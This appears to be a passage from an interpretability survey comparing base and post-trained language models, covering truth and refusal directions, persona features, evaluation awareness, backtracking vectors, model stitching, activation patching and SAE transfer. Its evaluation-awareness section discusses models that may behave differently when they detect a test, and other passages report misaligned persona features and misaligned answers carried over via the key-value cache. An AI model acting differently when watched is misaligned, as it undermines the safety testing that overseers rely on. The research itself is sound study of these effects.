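All six subjects use mostly simple, affirmative statements. Laubrock (2026) reports in *Represented but misread* that probes decode the truth of negated statements almost perfectly in every model tested, but that several base models don't use this information in their answers.

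### Why truth transfers better than refusal

This is probably partly because pretraining and post-training reward different things. Knowing what is true helps a model predict text, and post-training offers little reward for changing how the model represents it. Refusal, however, is a behaviour that developers use post-training to change. In the notation used for refusal, a difference in means is DΔ, where Δ lists how much each feature's strength differs between the two sets of texts. When the base and chat models read the same plain statements, true and false ones probably differ in the same features and in similar proportions. When the requests are harmful, the chat model is also preparing to refuse, so its Δ has large entries for features whose entries are small in the base model's Δ.

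The comparison also favours truth because Du and colleagues computed the truth vectors at the same layer and token in all the Llama models, whereas the Llama refusal directions come from different token positions. This mismatch can't fully explain why refusal transfers worse, since the base refusal direction also transferred badly in Gemma, where the positions match.

### Stored facts and confidence

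Du and colleagues studied factual knowledge by moving whole activations instead of single directions. They ran a model on a false statement, such as one placing Seattle in France, and replaced its activation at one layer and token with the activation from a matching true statement about Paris. If this pushed the answer from FALSE towards TRUE, that position carried some of the relevant knowledge. Repeating this at every layer and token maps where the model stores that knowledge.

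The maps for Llama's base and Instruct models have correlations of at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements. These correlations are weaker evidence of a shared representation than they look, because Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of each map's range to zero, so the maps can differ only at a few positions or at the edges of those positions. More importantly, a map shows where a model stores a fact, not which direction represents it, so two models trained from different random starts could well have the same map.

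Moving activations between the models is more informative. When Du and colleagues inserted the base model's activations into the chat model, the chat model almost always recovered the right answer. Inserting the chat model's activations into the base model often failed. They conclude that the base model's representations of facts still work after post-training, which also develops new ones. The success of the base-to-chat transfer supports shared coordinates, because the chat model's later layers could hardly use activations written in unrelated coordinates. As with the SAEs, a rotation alone would not explain the asymmetry, because it would have harmed both transfers about equally.

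Base and post-trained models often differ in confidence, meaning that they assign quite different probabilities to their answers. One influence on confidence is a small group of "entropy neurons" in the last layer, which have large output weights but barely affect which token ranks highest. They mainly change the scale of the final activation, which changes how concentrated the probabilities are. Du and colleagues compared these neurons across models, instead of comparing a direction. They identified ten per model, found that the base and post-trained sets mostly overlap and have similar weights, and concluded that these neurons can't explain the difference in confidence.

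That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The comparison covers the neurons' weights, but their influence also depends on how active they are. The same ten neurons could be much more active in the chat model and make it more confident. Feature drift can similarly change a model's behaviour without changing any directions.

### Personas and the assistant axis

Galichin and colleagues cite two studies of personas as evidence that fine-tuning reuses existing features. The first, by Wang and others at OpenAI (2025), identified "misaligned persona" features in base models. Fine-tuning on data with harmful content strengthened these features and led to broad misbehaviour. The second, by Chen and others (2025), found that fine-tuning on datasets with a particular personality changes behaviour through pre-existing "persona vectors". (Neither group is the Wang or Chen of earlier sections.)

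Whether such a result is evidence about base models depends on which model the direction came from. A vector that exists before fine-tuning on a personality dataset can still be a product of ordinary post-training if the fine-tuning started from a chat model. A feature found in a base model passes the decoding test. If it later becomes stronger, that is feature drift, and a transfer test would be needed to distinguish it from a change in direction.

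Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, examined personas in both the base and chat versions of one model. They asked three chat models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and oracle, and collected 1,200 responses per role. They averaged the middle-layer activations over the responses that fitted each role to get a vector for that role. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these role vectors varied most.

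In all three models, the leading component runs from fantastical or dramatic characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as evaluator and consultant. The default assistant persona lies close to the evaluator and consultant end. Lu and colleagues define the assistant axis as the mean activation of the default persona minus the mean of the role vectors. This axis has a cosine above 0.71 with the leading component at the middle layer.

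Lu and colleagues had the base version of Gemma 2 27B read responses that the chat version had written while playing roles, then repeated the analysis on the base model's activations. The resulting components were nearly identical to the chat model's. Lu and colleagues conclude that the differences between personas captured by these components are probably already present in base models and come from the pretraining text.

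This is good evidence for the decoding test. It is stronger evidence for a shared basis if the components match as vectors than if they only arrange the roles similarly. Gemma, Qwen and Llama arrange the roles similarly along the leading component, with correlations between models above 0.92, although they don't share weights or numbers of dimensions. A similar arrangement in a base model and its chat version would therefore show only that both models distinguish the same characters.

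Steering base models along the axis also changes what they write, promoting helpful human characters, such as consultants and coaches, and suppressing spiritual ones. In the chat models, the same end of the axis represents an AI assistant. Post-training seems to have placed the assistant among helpful professionals that the base model already represented. The label "assistant" therefore describes the chat model's use of the axis better than the base model's, so analysts who find a difference along it should use the label with care.

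### Evaluation awareness

A model is evaluation-aware if it distinguishes a test from ordinary use. This matters for safety testing because such a model may behave differently when tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, measured evaluation awareness in six open models. They repeated the measurements on the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3 at four published checkpoints: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, the model after direct preference optimization (DPO) and the final reasoning model, called Think.

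The direction comes from 16 pairs of prompts reused from Hua and others (2025), which differ only in whether the model appears to be talking to a real user or to an evaluator. It is the mean last-token activation on the user prompts minus the mean on the evaluator prompts. The direction was then tested as a probe on 100 real user messages and 100 questions from MASK, an honesty benchmark. The score, AUROC, is the probability that the probe ranks a random user message above a random benchmark question, so 0.5 is chance.

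At the best layer, the probe scored above 0.7 for every model, including the OLMo base checkpoints, while random directions scored close to 0.5. The score rose after supervised fine-tuning and then stayed about the same. The base models therefore represent something that separates the two kinds of prompt, though it may not be evaluation as such. User messages and benchmark questions also differ in subject, style and length, and at several OLMo layers the probe scored below chance, ranking the prompts in the wrong order. The 16 matched pairs make it less likely that the direction only picks up style, but a few words such as "evaluator" could account for much of the direction.

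The cosines between checkpoints show a clear break:

| OLMo 3 model | Base and any later checkpoint | Any two later checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.72 | at least 0.998 |
| 32B | 0.83 | at least 0.998 |

The direction turns by about 44 degrees between the base model and the fine-tuned checkpoints in the 7B model, and by about 34 degrees in the 32B model. It turns by less than 4 degrees among the later checkpoints. If a single feature rotated by these amounts at constant strength, its contributions to the base and fine-tuned models would differ by 75 percent of its length at 7B and 58 percent at 32B, while its contributions to two later checkpoints would differ by at most 6 percent. Comparing a supervised fine-tuned model with its successors would then be much safer than comparing either with the base model.

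The low cosines may reflect rotation, but as with refusal, the features that make up the direction may instead have changed in relative strength. The measurement position also matters. Heidari and colleagues apply the chat template and read the last token, where a fine-tuned model prepares its answer but a base model may have no clear prediction of what comes next. Repeating the measurement on the last word of the prompt itself would help separate these explanations.

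The effect test added the direction to the activations, and GPT-5.4 rated from 0 to 3 how clearly each answer showed awareness of being tested. Steering towards the evaluation side raised the average rating at every checkpoint, including the base models. In the 7B model, the peak increase grew with each stage of training and reached about 0.7 in Think. The paper's abstract describes this growth as general, but in the 32B model the peak increase was largest in the base checkpoint, smaller in the next two stages, and partly recovered to about 0.2 in Think. These experiments compare steered answers with unsteered ones, but not with answers steered by a random vector. At the highest strengths, the added vector is about as long as the activation itself, so some of the change could come from the disturbance alone.

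Heidari and colleagues did not test whether a vector from one checkpoint steers another, though they could do so easily because they already have the vectors for all the checkpoints. At a cosine of 0.72 or 0.83, the base vector would probably steer the later models to some extent. That would confirm that the models use related coordinates, but not that the vectors match closely enough for subtraction.

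How often models write about being tested changes differently over training than the direction does. Without steering, the share of answers with a rating above 0 rose from 0.5 percent in the 7B base model to 3.7 percent after supervised fine-tuning, and from 0.9 to 3.4 percent in the 32B model, where it later reached 6.1 percent. Within each model, the probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the answer would mention a test. The rank correlation was below 0.19 in absolute value in all six models, close to what random directions gave.

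In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) measured only the 32B model's written output, sampling eight answers to each of 444 safety prompts. At the last pretraining checkpoint, about 1.2 percent of the chains of thought mentioned that the prompt might be a test. Supervised fine-tuning raised this rate, DPO sharply reduced it, and reinforcement learning raised it again, by a factor of about 1.5 on average from the start to the end of that stage.

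The training data explains much of the first increase. Among 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both datasets, 21 percent of the example answers used for supervised fine-tuning mention a test, compared with 8 percent of the preferred answers used for DPO. The model may have learned partly to imitate these remarks. The internal direction measured by Heidari and colleagues barely changed between these stages. The two studies used different prompts, but together they suggest that training can change how often a model mentions tests without changing the direction that separates tests from ordinary use.

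### Backtracking in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before answering. They often backtrack, abandoning one line of reasoning for another with a remark such as "Wait". *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin et al., 2025) compares DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which backtracks, with Llama 3.1 8B, the base model it was made from.

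Ward and colleagues generated reasoning traces with the reasoning model and used GPT-4o to mark where backtracking occurred. They then ran both models on the same traces. For each model, they averaged the layer-10 activations between 13 and 8 tokens before a backtracking event and subtracted the overall average across the traces. These tokens usually lie near the start of the preceding sentence, so the resulting vector reflects what comes before the decision to backtrack, not the word "Wait" itself.

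The vector computed from the base model made the reasoning model backtrack about as much as the reasoning model's own vector did. The base model's vector worked better than several controls, including random noise and vectors for other parts of the reasoning, such as deduction. Multiplying it by the model's output matrix showed that it doesn't directly raise the probability of words such as "wait" or "but", so it isn't simply a direction for those words.

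Neither vector made the base model backtrack, so the direction fails the effect test there, even though the base model's own vector has a strong effect in the reasoning model. Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposed a representation the base model already had, and that only the reasoning model uses it to start backtracking. They suggest that it stands for something more abstract than backtracking and that the two models use it differently.

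The negative result is narrow because backtracking was measured only as the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm". If the direction represented doubt, for example, a base model might express it in other ways that this measure would miss. The finding also comes from a single pair of models. The two vectors have a cosine of 0.74, or an angle of about 42 degrees, which Ward and colleagues interpret as the same representation. The vectors clearly have much in common, but both come from the same texts, and the difference between them could matter.

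The direction is also a poor detector of backtracking. In the reasoning model, it is active across much of the text, sometimes without any backtracking, and some backtracking happens when it is inactive. Ward and colleagues think it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking.

Galichin and colleagues cite the backtracking direction as an example of an existing direction that reasoning fine-tuning amplifies. Ward and colleagues' results point more towards a change in readout, because adding the same vector to the base and fine-tuned models has different effects. A change in readout alters what later layers do with the direction, whereas feature drift alters how active it is. Both could happen in the same model, but they affect subtraction differently. If the direction is equally active in both models, it cancels out of the activation difference at layer 10, even though only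 one model goes on to backtrack. The subtraction is valid but misses the cause, which lies in the later layers' weights. A difference would appear only after those layers have acted on the direction.

### Results of the three tests

This section includes refusal for comparison. Du and colleagues found that adding the Llama base model's own refusal direction raised its refusal rate on harmless requests from 1 to 59 percent.

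| Direction | Decoding in the base model | Effect on the base model's output | Transfer of the same vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Yes, with 77 to 97 percent accuracy in Llama | Yes | Yes, from base to chat |
| Refusal | Yes, for harmful requests | Yes, though less cleanly in LLaMA 1 | Mostly works from chat to base, often fails from base to chat |
| Assistant axis | Yes, in Gemma 2 27B | Yes, promotes helpful human characters | Nearly identical components, which may reflect matching roles or matching vectors |
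| Evaluation awareness | Yes, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer | Yes, without a random-vector control | Untested; cosines of 0.72 and 0.83 |
| Backtracking | Not established; a poor detector even in the reasoning model | None on the measure used | Base vector works in the reasoning model; neither vector works in the base model |

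## Swapping layers, activations and probes between the two models

The transfer tests for truth, refusal and backtracking moved one vector at a time. If a base model and its chat version share a basis, larger parts should be interchangeable too. The chat model's upper layers should be able to continue from the output of the base model's lower layers, and a probe trained on one model should work on the other.

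### Joining two models with and without a map

Model stitching runs the lower layers of one model and feeds the resulting activations into the upper layers of another. Chen and colleagues, who used it to join models of different sizes, trace the method to Lenc and Vedaldi (2015) and Bansal and colleagues (2021). In this form of stitching, researchers learn a map between the two models' activation spaces. If a simple enough map can join the models, they conclude that both encode information similarly.

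Direct stitching leaves out the map. With U_chat for the chat model's upper layers, the two kinds of hybrid compute

learned: U_chat(P h_base + b)

direct: U_chat(h_base)

In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a common size for models with about 8 billion parameters, P and b contain about 16.8 million numbers that training can adjust until the hybrid works, while direct stitching adds no trainable parameters.

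Suppose one model is an internally rotated copy of the other, built as in *SliceGPT*. A learned map only has to find the rotation R for the hybrid to predict as well as the original. Learned stitching would therefore give a perfect score to a pair whose activation difference has no interpretable content. In a direct hybrid, the upper layers receive h instead of Rh. If R is a random rotation, these two vectors are almost perpendicular and the predictions collapse. This makes direct stitching a much stronger test of a shared basis, although the upper layers may still work under a small rotation.

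### What a learned map carries between different models

Chen and colleagues jointly fitted two affine maps, one from the smaller model to the larger and one back. Training minimized the squared error in both directions and penalized the maps if they didn't undo each other. The GPT-2 hybrid matched the smaller model's loss, but the Gemma 2 hybrid had a loss of 3.28, worse than either the 2-billion-parameter model (2.52) or the 9-billion-parameter model (2.36) alone.

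Because the maps are affine, they can also convert an SAE's weights. The downward map converts the encoder's directions, and the upward map converts the decoder's. The converted SAE reconstructs the larger model's activations poorly, partly because it can use only as many dimensions as the smaller model has. It needs further training, but in the Pythia pair it reached about 90 percent explained variance with 30 to 50 percent less computation than an SAE trained from scratch, even counting the computation for the maps.

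Features that respond to sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while features that respond to meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. Steering vectors for more common languages worked better after transfer.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted such maps between instruction-tuned models from three families: Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They converted probes and steering vectors by different rules. A steering vector δ is a displacement, so the map's offset cancels and the vector becomes M_AB δ in model B. A probe w instead computes a score w · h_A. Replacing h_A with its estimate from model B, M_BA h_B + b, gives

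w · h_A ≈ (M_BAᵀ w) · h_B + constant

so the converted probe is M_BAᵀ w. If the map is a pure rotation, the two rules give the same vector. For other maps they generally don't.

The converted probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. If a model's own probe has an AUROC of 0.90, a converted probe that keeps 85 percent has an AUROC of 0.84. Converted steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 pairings, but this is only a tendency, because nine of the 12 were inconclusive by criteria that Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. A real difference would not be surprising, because a probe only has to rank texts correctly, while a steering vector has to have the intended effect on every later layer.

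These experiments support the claim that the two models' representations are similar up to a linear map, but not that they share a basis, because a direction from one model works in the other only after the map has converted it.

### Centered kernel alignment

Laubrock stitched base and post-trained checkpoints directly because both derive from the same pretrained weights. The models were OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, an open Swiss model. Both have 32 layers and a published checkpoint taken after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Laubrock first checked the procedure with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two models arrange the same inputs.

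To compute linear CKA, researchers run n texts through both models and subtract each model's average activation. For each model, they then take the dot product of every pair of activations, which gives an n × n matrix K. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two matrices, treated as long lists of numbers:

CKA = Σ_ij K_base,ij K_chat,ij / (‖K_base‖ ‖K_chat‖)

Rotation doesn't change CKA, as with the similarity measures in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, because it preserves all dot products. A low CKA value shows that something other than a rotation has changed, such as the strengths of features.

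CKA between base and post-trained checkpoints of OLMo 2, Apertus and OLMo 3 was 0.97 to 0.999 at the tokens of the text and 0.44 to 0.99 at the position where the model forms its answer. Laubrock warns that the high values are weak evidence, because CKA is biased upwards when there are more dimensions than texts. Two sets of independent random vectors would score about 0.94 with 238 texts and 4,000 dimensions. The bias is smaller for real activations, which vary mostly along far fewer dimensions, but the contrast between the two positions is still more informative than either value. Gemma 3 changed more, with median values of 0.80 to 0.83 at the text and 0.20 to 0.31 at the answer.

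Perplexity, which is e raised to the prediction loss, is a better check because a rotation that disrupted the upper layers would raise it. On 40 texts, every Apertus hybrid had a perplexity between 6.0 and 6.7, and every OLMo 2 hybrid between 8.2 and 9.4. The loss therefore varied by no more than about 0.11 for Apertus and 0.14 for OLMo 2, however many layers came from each checkpoint. Layers that received unrelated coordinates could not predict text this well, so this is good evidence that the checkpoints share most of their basis.

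### Stitched models on two judgments

Laubrock used the hybrids to find which layers carry the effects of post-training on two tasks. The model had to judge whether a German text came from a human or an AI, and whether a negated statement, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", was true. The German texts are confidential or under copyright, but the statements are public.

The score for each text is the log probability of one answer minus that of the other. Its sensitivity is

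d′ = √2 · z(AUROC)

where the AUROC measures how well the score ranks AI texts above human ones (or true statements above false ones), and z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A d′ of 0 is chance, and a negative d′ means that the score tends to rank the texts the wrong way round.

Across six model families, post-training lowered d′ for authorship by 0.34 on average, although probes could detect authorship well. But post-training improved answers about negated statements. The two base models answered "False" to almost all of them, even though their activations distinguished true from false statements. Supervised fine-tuning largely or completely corrected this.

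The table shows d′ for 238 textbook summaries and 300 pairs of negated statements.

| Layers | Apertus, authorship | OLMo 2, authorship | Apertus, negation | OLMo 2, negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All base | 0.43 | −0.12 | −0.87 | 0.63 |
| All SFT | −0.04 | −0.50 | 4.15 | 3.20 |
| First 8 base, rest SFT | 0.59 | – | 4.15 | 3.76 |
| First 16 base, rest SFT | – | −0.01 | −0.94 | 0.38 |
| First 6 SFT, rest base | – | −0.48 | – | – |
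| First 8 SFT, rest base | −0.50 | – | 1.21 | – |

Post-training changed more than the final stages, since the upper layers don't determine the result for either judgment. For authorship, the early layers matter most, and using the SFT model's first eight layers is enough to remove Apertus's ability even when the 24 layers above come from the base model. For negation, the change is mostly in layers 9 to 16.

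The authorship results need more caution than the negation results. The effect is small, since Apertus's decline in d′ from 0.43 to −0.04 corresponds to a fall in AUROC from 0.62 to 0.49. Some hybrids also fell outside the range of the two checkpoints they came from. For example, a single SFT layer under base layers gave Apertus a d′ of 0.73, higher than either checkpoint. On a control task of judging facts, where the two checkpoints did about equally well, only one of 28 hybrids clearly fell outside the range, compared with 10 of 36 for authorship. But scores on the control task were far from chance, and scores near chance are easier to disturb. On short chat messages, early base layers removed the effect of fine-tuning in both models, but eight early SFT layers didn't reproduce it.

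### Exchanging activations at chosen positions

Stitching at a given layer replaces the activations at every token. Activation patching replaces them only at chosen tokens or in chosen components, so it can also show where in the prompt a change acts.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) is an early example, using Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it. The models read which object was in which of seven boxes, then had to complete a sentence such as "Box F contains the". Llama-7B was right 66 percent of the time, and the two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic were right 82 percent of the time.

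In Llama-7B, 72 attention heads were enough to do the task. The same heads recovered 97 percent of the accuracy of Vicuna, the chat version, and 88 to 89 percent for the two arithmetic versions, while random sets of heads recovered almost none. This shows that the same heads perform the task in all four models, but not that they use the same directions, because each model used its own weights for those heads.

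Prakash and colleagues patched activations from the fine-tuned models' heads into Llama-7B, which improved its performance. Llama-7B's other components could therefore use the fine-tuned models' activations. Fine-tuning still added to the circuit, since the circuits in the models fine-tuned on arithmetic had about 175 heads and roughly contained Llama-7B's.

Laubrock patched entire activations between the base and SFT checkpoints at selected parts of the prompt. In the authorship task, the prompt contained an instruction, the text, the question and an answer cue, in that order. At layer 16, swapping the activations at the text changed almost nothing, and the Apertus base model kept its d′ of 0.43 when given the SFT model's activations there. When it was given the SFT model's activations at the positions after the text, its d′ fell to −0.42. Giving the SFT model the base model's activations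 at those later positions raised its d′ from −0.04 to 0.41. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern.

OLMo 2 and Apertus differ in the lower layers. Exchanging text activations had no effect in OLMo 2 at any of the 12 layers tested. In Apertus, it carried 22 to 46 percent of the difference into the base model at layers 2 to 12, and none from layer 14 onwards.

The text matters more for negated statements. The table shows how much of the improvement the OLMo 2 base model gained when it received the SFT model's activations at one layer.

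| Layer | From the statement | From the tokens after it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 36% |
| 12 | 82% | 37% |
| 14 | 67% | 52% |
| 16 | 33% | 97% |

At layer 12, most of the improvement came from the statement's tokens, but by layer 16 most of it came from the tokens after the statement. The result was similar when the statement came before the question, so fine-tuning changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement even before the model has processed the question.

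The layer-12 result is also good evidence that the two models share a basis. The base model's upper layers had never received this improved representation of negation, yet they could use it without conversion, so fine-tuning must have encoded it largely in directions those layers already used.

In Apertus, the statement's tokens accounted for at most 23 percent of the improvement, while the tokens after it accounted for 96 percent by layer 10. The statement's tokens accounted for at most 19 percent in Gemma 3 4B and 45 percent in Gemma 3 12B. In the 12B model, the instruction and question before the statement accounted for 90 percent at layer 16 of 48. The Gemma results are less certain because the base models assigned only 19 and 26 percent of their probability to the two possible answers.

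### Probes trained on one checkpoint and tested on the other

Laubrock also trained probes on the base model and tested them on the final post-trained model, and vice versa. For each probe, Laubrock measured how much d′ fell compared with a probe trained and tested on the same model.

After transfer, authorship probes at the tokens of the text lost at most 0.15 on average at any depth. This was an easy test for many of them, because they already scored the maximum on most textbook and newspaper texts. Short chat messages are a better test, because probes scored between 1.30 and 2.48 on them within one model. The largest loss after transfer on these messages was 0.16.

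At the last token of the prompt, the loss grew with depth. In the upper third of the network, it averaged 0.7 to 1.9 for authorship and mostly 0.5 to 1.1 for the other judgments. Most transferred probes still worked to some extent, so the old directions kept part of their meaning. The rest of the loss need not come from rotation, since the features that make up the direction may have changed in relative strength, as with refusal. In four of the six families, newly trained probes also detected authorship less well after post-training on at least some texts, which suggests that some of the information had weakened.

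These tests are slightly easier to pass than a test that subtracts one model's activations from the other's. Before applying a probe, Laubrock standardized each model's activations using that model's own mean and spread. This isolates the direction, but it also removes offsets and differences in scale that would remain after subtraction.

### Exchanging caches and feed-forward blocks

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) exchanged only the information that later tokens receive from earlier ones. At each attention layer, a transformer computes a key and a value for every token. The key helps determine how much attention the token gets, and the value is the information it passes on. The model stores both in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them.

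Loos and Eberle trained 12 narrow behaviours into three models with LoRA, which learns a small addition to each weight matrix. Their "base" models were already instruction-tuned, so the experiments compare each chat model with a further fine-tuned version of it, not with a pretrained base model.

Habits such as always answering in German mostly transferred with the cache, as did some broader tendencies. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5 gave misaligned answers 7.2 percent of the time. The original model gave none on its own, but it gave them 4.8 percent of the time when it used the fine-tuned model's cache for all tokens. Skills such as extracting data into a fixed format mostly didn't transfer, which suggests that they depend on the fine-tuned weights while the model writes its answer.

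When a behaviour transfers, the original model's attention must be able to match the fine-tuned model's keys and use its values, so the two models share coordinates at least in these parts of the computation. The low learning rate made this more likely, because with higher learning rates or full fine-tuning, the fine-tuned model relied less on its cache.

In *The Convergence Gap*, Zhou (2026) swapped feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately, between pretrained and instruction-tuned models. For six pairs of these models, Zhou decoded a next-token prediction from each layer and measured its KL divergence from the model's final prediction. In the instruction-tuned models, these predictions stayed further from the final one until later in the network.

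In the five model pairs where Zhou exchanged blocks, the late blocks had the largest effect. Putting the instruction-tuned model's late blocks into the pretrained model raised the divergence in the last fifth of the layers by 0.34 on average, while early and middle blocks lowered it by 0.03 and 0.05. Random changes of matched size raised it by 0.003.

A side result from Gemma 3 4B is more relevant to whether the two models share a basis. Replacing the instruction-tuned model's late blocks with the pretrained model's lowered its accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test only from 51.7 to 48.3 percent. However, on prompts that tested its manner as an assistant, judges preferred the unmodified model's answers in 94.7 percent of comparisons. The pretrained blocks could evidently still read from the instruction-tuned model's residual stream and write to it usefully, even though the swap removed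 some of what post-training had added.

Laubrock cites Zhou as evidence that changes in late layers depend on altered earlier computation. Zhou's experiments don't address this, and Zhou explicitly leaves untested whether a late effect carries over to another checkpoint's earlier activations. Zhou's findings about late blocks also don't contradict Laubrock's about early and middle layers, because Zhou measures when a prediction settles, while Laubrock measures whether a particular judgment is correct.

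### Representation and readout

Laubrock concludes that post-training mostly preserves what a model represents about a text and changes the readout, meaning how the question turns that representation into an answer. In the experiment that supports this most clearly, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 authorship judgments of news texts.

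With correct labels, d′ on newspaper articles rose to 2.18, from −0.06 without the judgments. On short chat messages, it fell from 0.04 to −0.58, because properties that mark AI-written news are more common in human chat messages. Authorship probes transferred between the original and fine-tuned models with a loss of at most 0.02 at the text's tokens, except for one loss of 0.15. At the last token, the loss on newspaper articles was 2.09 in the upper layers. The training seems to have left the representation of the text mostly unchanged but changed how the model uses it to answer.

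The early-layer results limit this conclusion. It fits authorship in OLMo 2 best, where the text's activations carried none of the change at any layer tested. In the lower layers of Apertus, they carried part of it. For negation in OLMo 2, the text's representation carried most of the change at mid-depth, and the base model's readout could already use it. Post-training can therefore change the representation, the readout or both, depending on the model and the judgment.

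Even a change in readout can appear in the activations, because the question's tokens retrieve information from the text through attention. If post-training alters what they retrieve, their activations change. In nearly every case Laubrock traced, the activations at the tokens after the text carried most or all of the change by the middle of the network. The backtracking vector, by contrast, had different effects in the two models because their later layers responded to it differently.

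### Where to measure an activation difference

The evidence for a shared basis is strongest at the tokens of the text, where probes transfer with little loss. But from mid-depth onwards, a difference between the models measured at those tokens may miss the change that matters. Averaging the difference over ordinary web text has the same weakness, because such text usually contains no question and no place where an answer begins. *Narrow Finetuning* could still identify its models from such an average because their fine-tuning left a strong constant trace.

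The tokens after the text are a better place to look for changes in how the model answers, especially from the middle of the network upwards. A large difference there is harder to interpret because the coordinates are less certain, and it may be irrelevant to the answer. In Laubrock's training experiment, random labels reduced probe transfer at the last token by 0.86 on newspaper articles but left the answers to those articles at chance. Below mid-depth, the text and the instructions before it are also worth measuring, since both carried part of the change in some models.

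The prompt's format matters for the same reason. In Loos and Eberle's experiments, the effect of the cache jumped at a few tokens of the system prompt and chat template, which were identical in all training examples. This agrees with the finding that some crosscoder latents are active mainly on template tokens. In Zhou's experiments, the late layers of instruction-tuned models were further from the models' own final predictions than those of pretrained models were. On the same responses, the gap was 1.18 with the chat template and 0.55 without it. For skills that depend on the weights during generation, the difference should also extend to the answer's tokens.

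Activation patching can then show whether a difference affects behaviour. If researchers find a large difference at one layer and position, they can insert the base model's activation there and run the rest of the chat model. If the answer doesn't change, that difference alone probably doesn't explain why the two models answer differently.

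## When features rotate or new ones form

SAEs, layers and probes transfer between most of the model pairs described so far with modest losses. The clearest exception is the first-generation Gemma 2B, where the base and chat models' SAEs each failed on the other model. Such a failure can mean that the whole residual stream has rotated, that individual features have rotated, that new features have formed, or only that the average activation has shifted. Rotation makes it misleading to subtract one model's activations from the other's. New features and a shifted average are less of a problem, because each leaves a remainder along its own direction.

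### Large weight changes

The researchers who found the Gemma failure attribute it to the weights, which differ more between the base and chat versions than is usual for fine-tuned models. Such a large difference is a good reason to expect a failure, but it doesn't show whether fine-tuning rotated existing features, added new ones or did both.

Kutsyk and colleagues (2024), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, compared a similar case of failed transfer with a successful one. They studied a version of the first-generation Gemma 2B that an outside developer fine-tuned on Python code, and MetaMath-Mistral-7B, a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics problems. They applied each base model's SAE to the fine-tuned model, at layer 6 for Gemma and layer 8 for Mistral, using text from the SAE's training data. As in the earlier study, they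 excluded activations with outlier norms when computing the loss and the explained variance.

| | Mistral-7B, base | Mistral-7B, mathematics | Gemma 2B, base | Gemma 2B, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents active per token (L0) | 83 | 90 | 54 | 85 |
| Rise in loss with the SAE | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 4.21 |
| Explained variance | 68% | 58% | 97% | −1,027% |
| Latents never active | 0.8% | 0.6% | 48.1% | 0.1% |

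The average cosine similarity between the base and fine-tuned activations was 0.965 for Mistral and 0.669 for Gemma. Kutsyk and colleagues suggest measuring this similarity as a low-compute way to predict whether an SAE will transfer, though two pairs of models are too few to establish the relationship. The pairs also differ in other ways. The code model started from Gemma's chat version, so it went through two rounds of fine-tuning after pretraining. The first round was probably enough to prevent transfer, since the SAE had already failed to transfer between the base and chat versions.

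Either rotated features or a shift in the mean activation could produce an explained variance of −1,027 percent. The score compares the squared reconstruction error with the activations' variance around their mean. If fine-tuning moved the mean by 3.4 times the activations' typical distance from it, an SAE that kept adding the old mean would score this low even if it reconstructed everything else perfectly. Subtracting each model's own mean before applying the SAE would show how much of the failure comes from such a shift.

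The first-token activations are evidence against a rotation of the whole stream. In both pairs, the base and fine-tuned activations on the first token of each text had a cosine similarity close to 1, and Gemma's similarity fell only over the next few tokens. Such a rotation would have changed the first token's activation too, unless that activation lay along the axis of rotation.

Kutsyk and colleagues also correlated each latent's activation strength in the base model with its strength in the fine-tuned model on the same tokens. The average correlation was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.39 for Gemma, but about a tenth of the Gemma latents still reached 0.8. They later corrected their initial view that these latents also had the same effect on the output in both models. They had multiplied the same direction by both models' output matrices, so the similar results showed only that the output matrix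 had barely changed. The features' directions could have rotated while their activation patterns stayed the same.

In the comments on the post, a former Google employee guessed that Google had distilled the two Gemma models separately, training each to imitate a different larger model. This could explain an unusually large weight difference. The commenter added that both must still have started from similar models, or at least from the same embeddings, because otherwise the cosine would be near zero. Nobody there confirmed the guess, which could apply only to Google's base and chat versions because someone else made the code model.

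### Rotation measured one latent at a time

Averages over whole activations can't show which features have turned. A crosscoder can, through the cosine between each latent's two directions.

Lindsey and colleagues found that most shared latents align closely between Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. For a few thousand of the 1 million latents, however, the correlation was very low or negative. They did not investigate these latents in depth, but suspect that the chat model uses an existing concept in a new way.

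Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found a similar distribution for smaller models of the same kind, with a peak near 1 and a broad tail down to negative values. The shared latents in the tail were often active only in specific contexts, and many responded to a single token. In artificial activations with known features, larger rotations between the two models lowered more of the cosines. Real rotations can therefore produce a tail like this, but this doesn't show that they did so here.

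On Gemma 2 2B, the result depends heavily on the crosscoder, even for the same two models at the same layer. Minder and colleagues found a cosine above 0.9 for 90 percent of the shared latents in their L1 crosscoder but only 61 percent in their BatchTopK crosscoder, leaving about 5,400 less-aligned latents in the first and 24,300 in the second. Even 0.9 is a loose standard for subtraction, because it corresponds to an angle of 26 degrees. At that angle, a feature that is equally strong in both models would leave a remainder 45 percent as long as its own contribution.

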